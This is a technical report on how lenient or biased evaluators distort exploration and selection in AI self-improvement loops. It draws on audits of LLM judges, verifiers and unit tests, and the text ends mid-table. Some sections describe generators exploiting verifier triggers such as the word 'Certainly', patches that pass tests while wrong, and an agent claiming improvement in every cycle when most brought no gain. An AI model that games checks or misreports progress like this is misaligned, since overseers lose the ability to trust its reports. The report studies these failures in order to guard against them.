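# When biased feedback degrades exploration and when it degrades selection in learning systems

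## What are exploration and selection, and where does an evaluator's score enter each?

Many learning systems improve by producing candidate solutions, scoring them and keeping the ones that score well. Evolutionary algorithms improve designs and computer programs this way, reinforcement learning improves behaviour, and a newer family of tools improves the written instructions that a language model follows. The scores come from test suites, human raters or other models, and some scores are wrong. Feedback is biased when the errors favour some candidates or run mostly in one direction, and it can do harm at two stages, exploration and selection. Exploration determines which candidates the system produces or tries next, and selection determines which existing candidates it keeps, releases or reports.

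The difference between exploration and selection matters most where no person checks each step. In *What Improves, Who Drives It*, a survey of self-improving AI systems, Liu, Feng and colleagues (2026) group proposing, evaluating, selecting and applying changes as the "improver", and warn that unreliable feedback can misdirect the whole process. In another survey, *Self-Improvement of Large Language Models*, Yang, Xerri and colleagues (2026) describe evaluation as a layer that runs alongside every stage, from gathering training data to refining answers. Both descriptions are fair, but neither establishes where in the process a bad score does its damage, which requires examining the stages separately.

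The generator proposes candidates and can be a language model, a mutation operator or a sampling rule. The evaluator scores them. An evaluator that returns only pass or fail is a verifier, and a language model used as an evaluator is a judge. A candidate's true value is how good it is by the standard the designers care about, which can differ from its score. An oracle is an evaluator that people treat as correct. Consulting it at every step usually takes too many resources, so loops use a less demanding evaluator. One model can fill both the generator and evaluator roles. *Beyond Individual Intelligence* (2026), which applies the psychologist Donald Campbell's scheme of variation, selection and retention to language-model agents, notes that the selection signal then becomes largely self-referential.

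### One round of an improvement loop

In *The Winner's Curse in LLM Self-Improvement Loops*, Hu and Tang (2026) ran a simple loop with Qwen models (open language models from Alibaba). The models had to sort questions by type, sort bank customers' queries by intent, or solve school mathematics problems. Each model started with a one-sentence instruction, which it then rewrote.

In each round, the model receives its current instruction, a description of the task and four examples it got wrong, then writes four new versions of the instruction. The loop scores each version on a selection set of 16, 64 or 256 test items and subtracts the current instruction's score on the same items. If the best version scores any higher than the current instruction, it replaces it. The next round starts from whichever instruction was kept and uses examples that the model got wrong with that instruction.

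Most systems in this field elaborate on four steps: propose, score, keep and update. Hu and Tang also held out 600 items that the loop never used for feedback or selection. Accuracy on these items, called the held-out score, is their estimate of true value. The selection-set score tends to be higher than the held-out score because the best-scoring candidate owes its score partly to luck (the winner's curse).

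### Five places for a score

A score can enter a loop at five points:

1. Retraining the generator. The score changes the model's weights, so that it produces more of what scored well.
2. Feedback shown to the generator. The weights stay fixed, but the model reads scores, failures or comments before it writes the next candidate.
3. The choice of which candidate to build on, usually called the parent.
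4. The acceptance filter, which admits a new candidate or throws it away.
5. The final pick, which determines what the system returns at the end.

Retraining, feedback and the choice of parent all steer exploration because each changes what the generator will produce. The acceptance filter and the final pick are forms of selection.

GEPA (Agrawal, Tan and colleagues, 2025), a widely used tool for improving prompts, uses the evaluator's score in four of these five ways. It picks a parent from its pool according to past validation scores, runs it on a small batch of tasks, and shows a language model the scores and any text from the evaluator, such as a compiler's error message. The model writes a revision, which GEPA runs on the same batch and adds to the pool only if the batch score improves. When the budget runs out, GEPA returns the candidate with the best average score on the validation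 set. It does not use scores for retraining, because the model's weights stay frozen.

*Evolutionary System Prompt Learning for Reinforcement Learning in LLMs* (Zhang, Chen and Stadie, 2026) describes a method that trains a model under several competing system prompts at once. Training reinforces each answer according to its reward minus the average reward under the same prompt. The same rewards rank the prompts, and the ranking updates a rating that determines which prompts the method samples in later rounds. A copy of the model then reads the attempts made under the best prompt, along with their rewards, and uses them to edit that prompt. One mistaken reward can therefore affect the model's weights, the feedback used to edit the prompt, and the choice of which prompt to edit within a single iteration.

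Sharing scores like this saves tokens, since evaluation can use most of them. In *Lineage Is Memory*, Yang and Shi (2026) found that checking candidates took 85 to 98% of GEPA's tokens, and writing them only 2 to 15%. But sharing also makes it hard to trace a fault to exploration or selection. In Hu and Tang's early runs, the four failures shown to the generator came from the selection set, so a larger set gave the loop a more accurate filter and the generator more varied information. Either could have improved the result. For their main study, they drew the failures from a separate pool of 256 items, so that the size of the selection set affected only scoring.

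### The awkward case of parent selection

In evolutionary computing, "selection" means both choosing which candidates survive and choosing which ones breed. Under the definitions above, choosing which ones breed is part of exploration, because it determines what the next candidates will resemble without removing anything from the record or releasing anything to users.

*ShinkaEvolve* (2025), a system that evolves programs with language models, presents the choice of parent as a trade-off between exploration and exploitation. It ranks the programs and draws the one at rank *r* with probability proportional to *r*^(−α), so a higher α favors the top-ranked programs more. *Contrastive Concept-Tree Search for LLM-Assisted Algorithm Discovery* (2026) mixes a score-based choice with a uniform draw from the whole archive, regardless of score.

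Yang and Shi measured how much the choice of parent matters by running the same loop in two versions, one where every proposal edited the current best candidate and one where every proposal edited the original seed. Both versions used the same rules for recognising a new best and making the final pick. Editing the current best added 0.238 to held-out accuracy (on a scale from 0 to 1) across seven tasks, and a larger proposing model did not make up the difference. However, most of the tasks left out rules that the model could recover only from its failures, which favours any method that accumulates corrections. The feedback also changed along with the parent, because each new parent has its own list of failures, but both are part of exploration.

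A high score is also a poor guide to a candidate's worth as a parent. *From AI Assistant to AI Scientist*, a 2026 paper on agents that devise training algorithms, traced 21 rounds in which the search retained three parents each. In 11 of them, the parent of the best eventual descendant was not the top scorer. In 26 of 50 pairwise comparisons, about what chance would give, the order of the parents' scores at selection was the reverse of the order of their best descendants. The comparison covers only parents good enough to be retained, which narrows the range of scores and weakens any correlation, but it suggests that even a perfectly accurate score would guide exploration imperfectly.

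In a greedy loop like Hu and Tang's, a single comparison handles both selection and exploration, because the instruction that passes the filter is also the next parent. An error in that comparison can therefore change both what the loop keeps (a selection error) and what the model edits next (an exploration error). In GEPA, an error can affect one without the other. Its parents are candidates that hold the top score on at least one validation item, excluding any that another candidate matches or beats on every item. Suppose the validation set has 64 items and the evaluator wrongly passes a poor candidate on one of them. The candidate's average rises by about 1.6 points, which will seldom change the final pick. But if no other candidate passes that item, the false pass is enough to make the poor candidate eligible as a parent.

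### Kinds of error

Leniency, the tendency to score too high, can be uniform or differential. Uniform leniency raises every candidate's score by the same amount. Differential leniency raises the scores of some kinds of candidates more than others, as when a judge favors long answers.

Errors also differ in whether they follow a pattern. *Delay, Plateau, or Collapse* (Egashira, Vero and colleagues, 2026) defines random error as error that does not depend on the task or the answer once the correct verdict is fixed. For example, a verifier makes random errors if it passes each wrong answer with a probability of one in five. Systematic error depends on some feature of the task or the answer. A string-matching checker makes systematic errors if it rejects "0.5" where the answer key has "1/2". So does a checker cited in *Checking the Checkers* (Gupta and Joshi, 2026), a survey of verifier faults,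 which accepts answers that are off by one whenever the correct answer is 10,000 or more.

Gupta and Joshi call a systematic error exploitable only if it is a false positive whose trigger the generator can produce often enough for training to reinforce it. Egashira and colleagues built a simple example, a verifier that accepts any output containing a chosen word, such as "Certainly". A generator can learn to write that word, but it can't learn to trigger errors that occur at random.

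For verifiers, two rates summarise the errors. The true-positive rate (TPR) is the share of good candidates that the verifier accepts, and the false-positive rate (FPR) is the share of bad ones that it accepts. Their difference is Youden's J:

J = TPR − FPR

A perfect verifier has a J of 1, and one that does no better than chance has a J of 0. If a verifier accepts 90% of good candidates and 30% of bad ones, J is 0.6, which is also the difference between the average scores of good and bad candidates.

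J has two limitations. First, it doesn't distinguish between accepting bad candidates and rejecting good ones. A verifier that accepts every good candidate and 40% of the bad ones has a J of 0.6, and so does a strict one that accepts 60% of the good and none of the bad. Second, J depends on the candidates that the generator currently produces, so it can change even when the verifier doesn't. Suppose the "Certainly" verifier's only mistake is to accept wrong answers that contain that word. If 1% of wrong answers contain it, the FPR is 0.01 and J is 0.99. If the generator starts opening every answer with it, the FPR rises to 1 and J falls to 0. Under random error, by contrast, the rates stay constant during training, as Egashira and colleagues point out.

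### Ranking and threshold

Whether leniency does harm depends on how the system uses the score. If three candidates, A, B and C, have true values of 60, 55 and 50, and the pass mark is 58, an accurate evaluator passes only A.

| | True value | 10 added to all | 12 added to C alone |
|---|---|---|---|
| A | 60, pass | 70, pass | 60, pass |
| B | 55, fail | 65, pass | 55, fail |
| C | 50, fail | 60, pass | 62, pass |
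| Top scorer | A | A | C |
| Youden's J | 1 | 0 | 0.5 |

Adding 10 to every score doesn't change the ranking, but it makes the filter useless because all three candidates now pass. Adding 12 to C alone harms the filter less, since it still rejects B, but makes the worst candidate the winner. The uniform error is worse as measured by J. However, a system that returns only its top scorer loses no true value from the uniform error and 10 points from the differential one.

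The same arithmetic applies to exploration, but the effect of a bonus depends on how the method uses scores. ShinkaEvolve's rule uses only ranks, so a uniform bonus doesn't change any candidate's odds of becoming a parent, whereas the bonus for C would make C the most likely parent. The older "roulette wheel" method draws parents in proportion to their raw scores, so a uniform bonus brings the odds closer together, and A's share of the draws falls slightly, from 36.4% to 35.9%. A keep-if-better filter like Hu and Tang's compares each candidate with the current one rather than with a fixed pass mark, so a bonus that both receive cancels out.

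Uniform leniency can still degrade exploration when the score is only pass or fail, because if everything passes, the generator has no failures to read. Yang and Shi's loop stops once a candidate passes every search item. Gupta and Joshi note that in retraining methods that compare each answer with others to the same question, the model learns nothing from a group in which every answer passes.

### Bookkeeping for one round

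Evolutionary biology has an exact way to keep the accounts of a round. The Price equation, named after George Price, who derived it while working on evolutionary theory in London, splits the change in a population's average into two parts. Gardner (2020), in *Price's equation made clear*, gives it as:

change in average *z* = Cov(*w*, *z*) + E(*w* Δ*z*)

Here *z* is a candidate's value and Δ*z* is the value of its offspring minus its own. The weight *w* is the candidate's share of the offspring divided by its share of the parent population, so *w* averages 1. The covariance is the selection term, which is positive when better candidates leave more offspring. The other term, which Gardner calls transmission, is the average of Δ*z*, with each parent weighted by its share of the offspring.

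The equation is an identity that follows from the definitions, so it predicts nothing. Gardner reports that critics have compared it to a footballer's plan to win by scoring more goals than the other team. This is not a defect when the equation is used for accounting. The equation also applies outside biology. *The Price equation reveals a universal force-metric-bias law of algorithmic learning* (Frank, 2025) uses the same split to describe learning algorithms such as gradient descent.

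Suppose four candidates have true values of 40, 50, 60 and 70, an average of 55. An accurate filter keeps 60 and 70, and each produces half of the offspring, so the weights are 0, 0, 2 and 2. The kept candidates average 65, so the selection term is +10. If each offspring is 2 points worse than its parent, the transmission term is −2 and the average rises by 8, to 63.

| | Kept | Selection term | Transmission term | Change in average |
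|---|---|---|---|---|
| Honest filter | 60 and 70 | +10 | −2 | +8 |
| Lenient filter | 50 and 70 | +5 | −2 | +3 |
| Honest filter, worse offspring | 60 and 70 | +10 | −6 | +4 |

If the filter overrates the candidate scoring 50 and keeps it instead of the one scoring 60, the result drops by 5 points. If the generator's offspring score 6 points below their parents instead of 2, the result drops by 4. Losses of that size are ordinary. After the first rewrite in Hu and Tang's loops, only 4 to 39% of new instructions improved on the current one, and rewrites changed the score by an average of −0.2 to −13.5 points, depending on the model and the task.

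The calculation is correct only if *z* is true value. Suppose the lenient filter kept the candidate worth 50 because it scored that candidate at 65. By the filter's scores, the four candidates average 58.75 and the two survivors average 67.5, so the loop's log records a selection gain of 8.75 when the real gain was 5.

An average can also be the wrong measure. Bassett, Potter and De Jong argue in *Applying Price's Equation to Survival Selection* that people who run evolutionary algorithms usually want the best individual, so they adapt the equation to the upper end of the population. In the example, the lenient filter still keeps the 70, so a team that releases only its best candidate would have lost nothing yet.

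Errors in filtering and in generation also differ in their effects after a single round. If the filter was at fault and the loop keeps a record of what it rejected, someone can rescore the old candidates with a better evaluator and recover the 60. If the score misdirected the generator, there may be nothing to recover, because the generator never wrote the candidates that better feedback would have led to. This loss can also show up later in the selection term, even if the filter makes no mistake. Gardner's selection term equals the slope of *w* on *z* multiplied by the variance of *z*, so it vanishes when all the candidates are alike. Suppose faulty feedback has made the generator repetitive, and the next four candidates are worth 47.5, 52.5, 57.5 and 62.5. Their average is still 55, but their spread is half what it was, so an accurate filter that keeps the top two gains 5 points instead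 of 10.

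## How lenient are the evaluators that AI systems rely on?

Researchers audit an evaluator by running it on outputs already judged by people or by a more thorough check. Many audits report the true-positive rate along with the true-negative rate, which is the share of bad outputs that the evaluator rejects, or 1 minus the false-positive rate. Most evaluators accept some bad outputs and reject some good ones, but seldom at equal rates. Language-model judges tend to accept too much, while programs that compare an answer with a key tend to reject too much.

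### Judges

In *Beyond Consensus*, Jain, Ahmed and colleagues (2025) tested 14 models as judges of feedback that language models had written on 366 faulty Python programs by high-school students. Human experts labelled the comments from six of the feedback-writing models as valid or invalid. Most judges accepted more than 96% of the valid comments but typically rejected fewer than 25% of the invalid ones. Gemini 2.5 Pro rejected the largest share of invalid comments, 53.5%, but also accepted the smallest share of valid ones, 83.8%.

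Overall accuracy doesn't reveal this leniency, because only about 7.5% of the comments were invalid. A judge that accepts 96% of valid comments and rejects 25% of invalid ones is right about 91% of the time, while one that accepts every comment would be right 92.5% of the time. Used as a filter, the first judge would lower the share of invalid comments only from 7.5% to about 6%.

Judges of computer-use agents, which carry out tasks by clicking and typing, also tend to be lenient. In *OSReward* (Sun, Cheng and colleagues, 2026), three annotators labelled each of 1,019 recorded runs as a success or a failure, and senior reviewers settled disagreements. Twenty-seven models then judged each run from its last five screenshots and the agent's reasoning and actions. Sun and colleagues report that every judge's most common error was accepting an unfinished task. Wrong acceptances outnumbered wrong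 rejections by three to one overall and by about two to one among the strongest judges.

Leniency varies widely between judges. Claude Opus 4.8 passed 11% of the failed runs, while Qwen3-VL-30B, a small open model, passed 54%. On 284 especially difficult runs, Qwen3-VL-30B passed nearly all the failures. A few judges were strict. Claude Haiku 4.5, for example, rejected 19% of the successful runs and accepted 13% of the failed ones.

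The judges relied heavily on the agent's own account of what it did. When Sun and colleagues removed the agent's step-by-step text, 22.7% of verdicts changed. Changing the screenshots altered only 5 to 7% of verdicts, no more than rerunning the judge on the same input. A failed run that ends with a confident claim of success is therefore easy to mistake for a successful one.

Some of what looks like leniency may be missing evidence. In a small pilot reported in *When Do Agent Loops Mistake Stagnation for Progress?* (Park and Choi, 2026), an agent made repeated changes, and a hidden simulator of users measured their effects. The agent called its change an improvement in all 54 cycles, although 56% of them brought no measured gain. A strong separate judge read the full text of the work and the latest edits but couldn't see the simulator's results. Of the cycles it accepted, 44% had made things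 worse. On another task, where the text contained the evidence of success, the same judge made no false acceptances. A better judge would not have been enough for the first task, because the information it needed was in the simulator's results.

Gupta and Joshi also report that some judges can be led to approve answers with no content at all.

### Answer checkers, unit tests and strict reviewers

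Rule-based answer checkers extract a final answer and compare it with a key. In the mathematics results that Gupta and Joshi collected, at least 99% of the answers these checkers accepted were correct, but they accepted only 86 to 93% of correct answers on average. On general science questions, they accepted 35 to 58% of correct answers. One audit of 226,000 rejected answers found that 38.5% were correct, and that most of these had been rejected because of their language, formatting or notation. A wrong answer seldom matches the key by accident, but a correct one can take many forms that the checker's developers did not foresee.

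Unit tests, which run a program on chosen inputs and compare the results with the expected ones, more often err by accepting incorrect programs, because a program can handle every chosen input and still fail on others. HumanEval is a standard set of short programming problems. When researchers gave it 80 times as many tests, models' pass rates fell by up to 19 to 29%. SWE-bench Verified uses repair tasks from real software projects. For 28.5% of the sampled tasks, an automated attacker found a patch that passed the tests but was known to be wrong.

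Adding tests does not always fix such gaps. Gupta and Joshi cite a case in which language models wrote tests to repair them, and 61.9% of the new tests were defective and rejected the correct patch. Even Lean, a program that checks formal proofs, verifies only that a proof establishes the formal statement, which may not capture the intended problem. Gupta and Joshi conclude that whether an evaluator errs toward leniency or strictness depends on what it checks and who built it, rather than on its type.

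Language models that review code are a clear exception to the pattern of lenient judges. Jin and Chen (2026), in *Are LLMs Reliable Code Reviewers?*, gave five models a task description and a program, and asked whether the program met the description. Each of the more than 700 tasks had one correct and one buggy program. With a plain yes-or-no prompt, the models rejected between 25% and 75% of the correct programs, depending on the model and the benchmark. They usually accepted few of the buggy ones, though Mistral Small accepted 40% on one benchmark.

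Asking for more reasoning often made the reviewers stricter without making them better. When GPT-4o had to explain its verdict and propose a fix, it rejected 73.2% of correct HumanEval programs, up from 26.2%, and accepted no buggy ones, down from 2.4%. Across the five models, nearly half of the explanations for wrong rejections alleged a flaw in the program's logic, and another 14% invented a requirement. The prompt probably encourages this, since proposing a fix requires finding a fault. The bugs were planted or already known, and most of the programs were short, so the bugs may be easier to spot than a capable generator's mistakes.

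The table shows some of these evaluators on a common scale. Their tasks differ, so the rows can't be used to rank them. The figures for Jain and colleagues' judges are approximate.

| Evaluator and task | Good accepted (TPR) | Bad accepted (FPR) | Youden's J |
|---|---|---|---|
| Typical judge, feedback on student code (Jain and colleagues) | 96% | 75% | 0.21 |
| Qwen3-VL-30B, computer-use runs (Sun and colleagues) | 99.8% | 53.7% | 0.46 |
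| Claude Opus 4.8, computer-use runs (Sun and colleagues) | 91.1% | 11.1% | 0.80 |
| Language-model verifier, mathematics (Gupta and Joshi) | 83.8% | 33.6% | 0.50 |
| Rule-based checker, same mathematics set (Gupta and Joshi) | 89.6% | 0% | 0.90 |
| GPT-4o, yes-or-no code review (Jin and Chen) | 73.8% | 2.4% | 0.71 |
| GPT-4o, review with explanation and fix (Jin and Chen) | 26.8% | 0% | 0.27 |

GPT-4o's strict reviews reject most of the good candidates, while the typical judge of student feedback accepts most of the bad ones, yet the two have similar values of J.

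A judge can also be more generous than other judges on one benchmark but not on another. In *CyclicJudge*, Zhu, Tieleman and colleagues (2026) had five models score one another's answers on MT-Bench, a set of general conversations, and on MindEval, a set of simulated mental-health support sessions. The Gemini judge was the most generous of the five on MT-Bench, with an average of about 9.0 out of 10 against 8.2 for the whole panel. On MindEval it averaged about 3.5 out of 5, slightly below the panel's 3.6. These comparisons between judges can't measure any leniency that all five share.

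Zhu and colleagues' scores also show differential leniency. On MT-Bench, four judges ranked the Qwen model last, but the Qwen judge ranked it joint first. That judge gave all five models averages between 7.87 and 8.02, so a small bias toward the Qwen model was enough to change the order.

### Why a leniency figure does not stay fixed

An audit measures an evaluator's error rates on one set of outputs, and those rates can change when a different model generates the outputs. In *Variation in Verification*, Zhou, Xu and colleagues (2025) had 15 models solve problems and judge solutions without an answer key. On mathematics, Qwen2.5-72B rejected 68% of the wrong solutions from the small model Llama-3.1-8B, but only 17% of those from the stronger Qwen3-32B. Its J on the stronger model's solutions was therefore at most 0.17, the value it would have if it accepted every correct solution.

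The explanation is that weak and strong models tend to make different kinds of errors. Weak models often contradict themselves or make other surface errors. Strong models more often make one early mistake, such as missing a case, and then reason consistently from it, so the result looks sound. Zhou and colleagues checked this with a separate judge and found that surface errors became rarer as generators became more capable.

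The fall from 0.68 to 0.17 comes from one striking pair of generators, not an average. The stronger generator in that pair belongs to the same family as the judge, which may have made the drop larger. But nearly all the judges had lower true-negative rates with stronger generators, in mathematics, general knowledge and verbal reasoning. Zhou and colleagues compared different generators rather than following one as it improved, and their judges had no answer key. Gupta and Joshi therefore treat it as a hypothesis that true-negative rates also fall for evaluators with an answer key as a generator improves.

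A correction based on an old audit can fail if the judge's error rates have changed since. Jain and colleagues estimated each judge's error rates from human-labelled feedback and used them to correct the judge's estimates of how often other generators were right. The largest error after correction was 1.2%. The method assumes that a judge's error rates are the same for every generator, which worked for six generators whose comments were valid 86 to 95% of the time but is much less safe in a loop meant to improve the generator.

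Measured leniency also varies with how closely the evaluator is related to the generator. Zhou and colleagues observed that evaluators often work out their own answer and compare it with the one they are judging. If an evaluator makes the same mistake as the generator, it will accept the wrong answer.

In *User Feedback Provides a Unique Signal that LLMs Can not Detect*, Don-Yehiya, Choshen and Abend (2026) planted errors in good answers and asked models to repair them, with and without feedback about the error. They then gave Gemini 3 Flash pairs of repairs written by a smaller model, Qwen3-8B, in which only the repair made with feedback had fixed the error. Gemini chose the correct repair in 87.7% of the pairs when it could fix the same error unaided, and in 72.2% when it had needed feedback. Gemini had written neither repair, so a preference for its own writing can't explain the gap. The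 errors it couldn't fix unaided may have been harder for any judge to see. Either way, a model that judges its own work will be least reliable on the errors it can't fix without feedback.

Adding judges helps less than one might expect, because they tend to fail on the same cases. Sun and colleagues found that a majority vote among three top judges gained about one percentage point over the best single judge, although on 99% of the runs at least one judge in the pool was right. Gupta and Joshi cite a study in which nine leading judges were equivalent to about two independent votes. Changing the voting rule can help a little more. In Jain and colleagues' experiment, a majority vote of the 14 judges rejected 19.2% of the invalid comments. Letting any four judges veto a comment raised this to 30.9% and still accepted 95.5% of the valid ones.

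### Judging research

Research proposals are harder to audit because they have no answer key. *TASTE* (Baig, Joren and Benton, 2026) instead uses the preferences of experienced AI safety researchers. Ten researchers scored proposals written by Claude Opus 4.6, then discussed their disagreements in pairs and revised their scores. The benchmark keeps 92 pairs of proposals in which one researcher, with strong confidence, scored one proposal at least two points higher than the other on a five-point scale. Other researchers' scores agreed with these choices an estimated 77% of the time.

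The best model, Claude Fable 5, agreed 60% of the time. The others were close to the 50% expected from guessing, including Claude Opus 5 and GPT-5.6 Sol, even though both were at the frontier on general tests of AI agents. With so few pairs, each score has a margin of error of roughly 10 points, so the order of the models means little.

This weakness is a problem with ranking rather than a high pass rate, because the model has to choose one of two proposals and uniform leniency cancels out. Baig and colleagues traced part of the problem to a systematic error. The models gave too much weight to how well each proposal answered its motivating question, even though their instructions told them not to. Fable 5 chose correctly on 69% of the 74 pairs whose proposals answered different questions. Together with its overall score, this implies that it was right on only about four of the other 18 pairs,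 which is worse than guessing.

The human judgments used as the standard are also shaky. Researchers agreed with one another only 53% of the time before discussion, counting judgments at every level of confidence. A commenter discussing *TASTE* on the online forum LessWrong objected that the researchers had about ten minutes per proposal and that the models used few tokens and could not search the web. More effort might raise both scores, but the benchmark can't measure by how much.

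Models do much better at choosing experiments. *TasteVal* (Jaffe and Sherburn, 2026) sets eight open-ended problems in AI research. The model being tested designs an experiment, a separate coding agent runs it and reports the results, and the model decides what to try next. *TasteVal* measures skill by how much computation the experiments use, so a model that reaches an expert's score with half the computation counts as twice as good. The baseline is the best attempt at each problem by any of 24 recruited experts. *Can AI Out-Research My PhD Advisor?* (Hall and Myers, 2026) cites findings that models have overtaken human experts in this kind of skill, after doubling their performance every three months from the end of 2025.

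The two results are compatible because the tasks test different abilities. TasteVal tests the model as the generator in an improvement loop, where the problem is fixed and each experiment returns evidence that can correct a bad guess. TASTE tests the model as the evaluator, which has to judge which project is worth doing before anyone has run anything and never sees a result. The scoring also differs, because TasteVal measures progress on the problem, so a model can beat the experts. TASTE measures agreement with experts, so a model with better judgement than theirs would lose marks wherever it disagreed.

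Hall and Myers found a similar contrast in political science when they compared the newest models with the published work of a leading political scientist. The models designed better studies but mostly failed to pick better questions.

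## What goes wrong when a faulty score only decides what is kept?

Faulty selection is easiest to study with a fixed generator, one that never takes the scores as input, trains on them or builds on earlier winners. A wrong score then has no effect on later candidates, so it can only let a bad candidate through or rank the wrong one first. Short formulas give the size of both losses.

### What a pass/fail filter lets through

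Let *p* be the share of the generator's candidates that are good. Out of everything the generator writes, the filter accepts a fraction *p*·TPR rightly and a fraction (1 − *p*)·FPR wrongly. The share of accepted candidates that are good is the filter's precision:

precision = *p*·TPR / (*p*·TPR + (1 − *p*)·FPR)

Suppose 20 of 100 candidates are good, and the judge is as lenient as the typical judge of student feedback in Jain and colleagues' audit, with a TPR of 0.96 and an FPR of 0.75. On average it accepts 19.2 of the good candidates and 60 of the 80 bad ones, so 24% of what it accepts is good, compared with 20% without a filter. If it accepted only 5% of the bad candidates, or four of them, 83% of what it accepted would be good. *When Does Verification Pay Off?* (2025) calls the improvement over the unfiltered generator the "verifier gain", which is 4 percentage points for the lenient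 judge and 63 for the stricter one.

A filter multiplies the odds that a candidate is good by TPR/FPR, which is 1.28 for the lenient judge and 19.2 for the stricter one. Two filters can have a similar Youden's J even when this ratio differs greatly. GPT-4o's strict code reviews have a J similar to the lenient judge's, but applied to these 100 candidates they would give a precision of 100% instead of 24%, because GPT-4o accepted no buggy programs. However, the generator would have to write about 19 candidates for each one GPT-4o accepted, compared with 1.3 for the lenient judge. GPT-4o's FPR of zero is also unlikely to hold outside the test, and if the real rate were 1%, precision would be 87%.

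Leniency alone can't push precision below *p*, the share of good candidates in the generator's unfiltered output, as long as the filter accepts good candidates at at least as high a rate as bad ones. This limit depends on the generator staying fixed, so it no longer applies if the generator is trained on the same judge's verdicts.

### Why more attempts don't help past a point

A common response to a weak generator is to resample until something passes. If attempts at a task are independent, each accepted candidate has the same chance of being good, however many rejections came before it. Unlimited resampling therefore reaches the filter's precision and stops there. Iyengar (2026), in *Sample, Mix, or Verify?*, gives the exact chance of submitting a good candidate after *N* attempts:

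success = precision × (1 − (1 − *s*)^*N*)

Here *s* is the share of all candidates the filter accepts, so the second factor is the chance that at least one candidate passes. The table applies the formula to the two judges above.

| Attempts | At least one good candidate exists | Good one submitted, FPR 0.75 | Good one submitted, FPR 0.05 |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 20% | 19% | 19% |
| 2 | 36% | 23% | 34% |
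| 5 | 67% | 24% | 61% |
| 10 | 89% | 24% | 77% |
| 20 | 99% | 24% | 82% |

With one attempt, the judges do equally well. By the twentieth, a good candidate almost certainly exists, but the system with the lenient judge still submits a bad one three times out of four. Iyengar shows a similar gap in real data from MATH, a benchmark of competition problems. With enough samples, the small model Llama-3-8B produced at least one correct answer to 98% of the problems, but accuracy stayed near 43% when the most common answer was chosen.

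Stroebl, Kapoor and Narayanan (2024) argued early on, in *The Limits of Inference Scaling Through Resampling*, that false positives limit what resampling can achieve. They sampled at least 200 programs per task from each model, filtered them with HumanEval's original tests, and used the much larger test set in its extended version to judge which programs were actually correct. In one task, the program must return the positive numbers in a list. A faulty program that converted decimals to whole numbers passed because the original tests contained only whole numbers.

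Among programs that passed, those from weaker models were more likely to be wrong. For several models, the share of passing programs that were correct was lower than GPT-4o's accuracy on a single attempt, so no amount of resampling could bring those models up to that accuracy.

Stroebl and colleagues use "false positive rate" for the share of passing programs that are wrong, which this report calls 1 minus precision. Iyengar measures the standard FPR, the share of wrong programs that pass, and finds that it rises with the generator's ability. The two findings are compatible. Suppose a weak model is right 30% of the time and 10% of its wrong programs pass, while a strong model is right 90% of the time and 30% of its wrong programs pass. If the tests accept every correct program, precision is 81% for the weak model and 97% for the strong one, because the strong model writes far fewer wrong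 programs.

When tasks vary in difficulty, precision can fall as attempts increase. Suppose half the tasks are easy, with 50% of attempts good, and half are hard, with 1% good. The filter accepts every good candidate and 5% of bad ones. After one attempt per task, 87% of accepted candidates are good, because nearly all come from easy tasks. With unlimited attempts, every hard task also gets an accepted candidate, and the share of good ones drops to 56%. Stroebl and colleagues found this pattern in their data. Errors climbed steeply for some models and slowly for others, and the researchers could not explain the difference.

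They also assigned a penalty to submitting a wrong program. If a correct program is worth 1 and a wrong one loses *c*, submitting is worthwhile only when precision exceeds *c*/(1 + *c*), which is 80% for a penalty of 4. In their experiments with that penalty, the best number of attempts was five or fewer for all four models, even with computation treated as free. The tests in this study were written by people and rejected no correct programs. This is a favourable case, because tests written by language models can both accept wrong programs and reject correct ones.

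Another common remedy is to ask the judge several times and take the majority verdict, but this can lower precision. Suppose a judge always accepts correct answers. 40% of the wrong answers look plausible, and the judge accepts each of these with probability 0.8. It always rejects the rest. A single verdict accepts 32% of wrong answers, but a majority of three accepts 36%, because voting makes the judge's more likely verdict on each answer even more likely. With *p* at 0.2, precision falls from 44% to 41%. Iyengar proves that extra votes lower the ceiling whenever they increase false acceptances by a larger factor than true ones. Real judges met this condition on a set of mathematics problems, where a third of the wrong answers fooled at least six of eight judges, but not on GPQA, a set of difficult science questions.

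### When the evaluator gives a graded score

A ceiling set by one pass mark is not final if the evaluator gives graded scores, because the designers can raise the mark. Dorner, Chen and colleagues (2025), in *ROC-n-reroll*, work out what happens as it rises. Their analysis uses the ROC curve, which plots the TPR against the FPR at every possible pass mark. For resampling with an ever stricter mark, the eventual accuracy depends only on the curve's slope at its starting point, where the filter accepts almost nothing. That slope, *L*, is how many times likelier a good candidate is than a bad one to receive the very highest scores:

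eventual accuracy = *L*·*p* / (*L*·*p* + 1 − *p*)

With *p* at 0.2, an *L* of 20 gives 83% and an *L* of 100 gives 96%. Returning the best-scoring of *N* candidates has the same limit but needs more samples on average to reach a given accuracy.

As selection becomes more demanding, a judge's average leniency therefore matters less and its errors among the top scores matter more. Suppose a judge gives every good candidate 9 out of 10 and nearly every bad one 1, but 1% of bad candidates contain something that earns them a 10. An audit with a pass mark of 9 would find a false positive rate of 1% and a Youden's J of 0.99. If the generator is right 20% of the time, 96% of the candidates that pass this mark are good. If the judge instead picks the best of 10 candidates, its pick is good 83% of the time. With 100 candidates this falls to 45%, and with 1,000 it is close to zero, because some bad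 candidate almost always has a 10. Ranking can therefore be worse than picking a candidate at random, even though the generator has learned nothing about the flaw.

Dorner and colleagues prove that extra candidates can lower accuracy only when some higher range of scores contains a smaller proportion of good candidates than a lower range. They also prove that accuracy with few candidates can't be used to predict the eventual accuracy, because early results depend on how the judge treats ordinary candidates. In their experiments on school mathematics, a 4-billion-parameter judge and a 32-billion-parameter judge from the same family did equally well with few candidates and differed only with more.

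### The winner's curse

The top scorer's score overstates its true value on average, even when the evaluator is unbiased. Suppose the candidates' true values have a standard deviation of *s* points, and each score adds an independent random error with a standard deviation of *e*. The scores then have a standard deviation of √(*s*² + *e*²). With four candidates and normally distributed scores, the highest score is on average 1.03 standard deviations above the mean, so the top scorer's apparent lead over the average candidate is 1.03 × √(*s*² + *e*²).

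Only part of that lead is real. The share of the variation in scores that comes from true differences is

*h*² = *s*² / (*s*² + *e*²)

and on average the same share of the winner's lead is real. Animal breeders use this rule to predict how much a herd will improve when they breed from its best performers, and write it as *R* = *h*²*S*. *S* is how far the chosen parents exceed the herd's average, and *R* is how far their offspring will. In the terms of the Price equation, *S* is the selection gain that a loop's log records and *R* is the gain in true value.

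Random error shrinks with the square root of the number of test items. If the true spread is 3 points and 16 items give an error of 9 points, 256 items reduce the error to 2.25 points, which is smaller than the spread.

| Candidates | Test items for each | Error (points) | Apparent lead | Real lead |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 4 | 16 | 9 | 9.8 | 1.0 |
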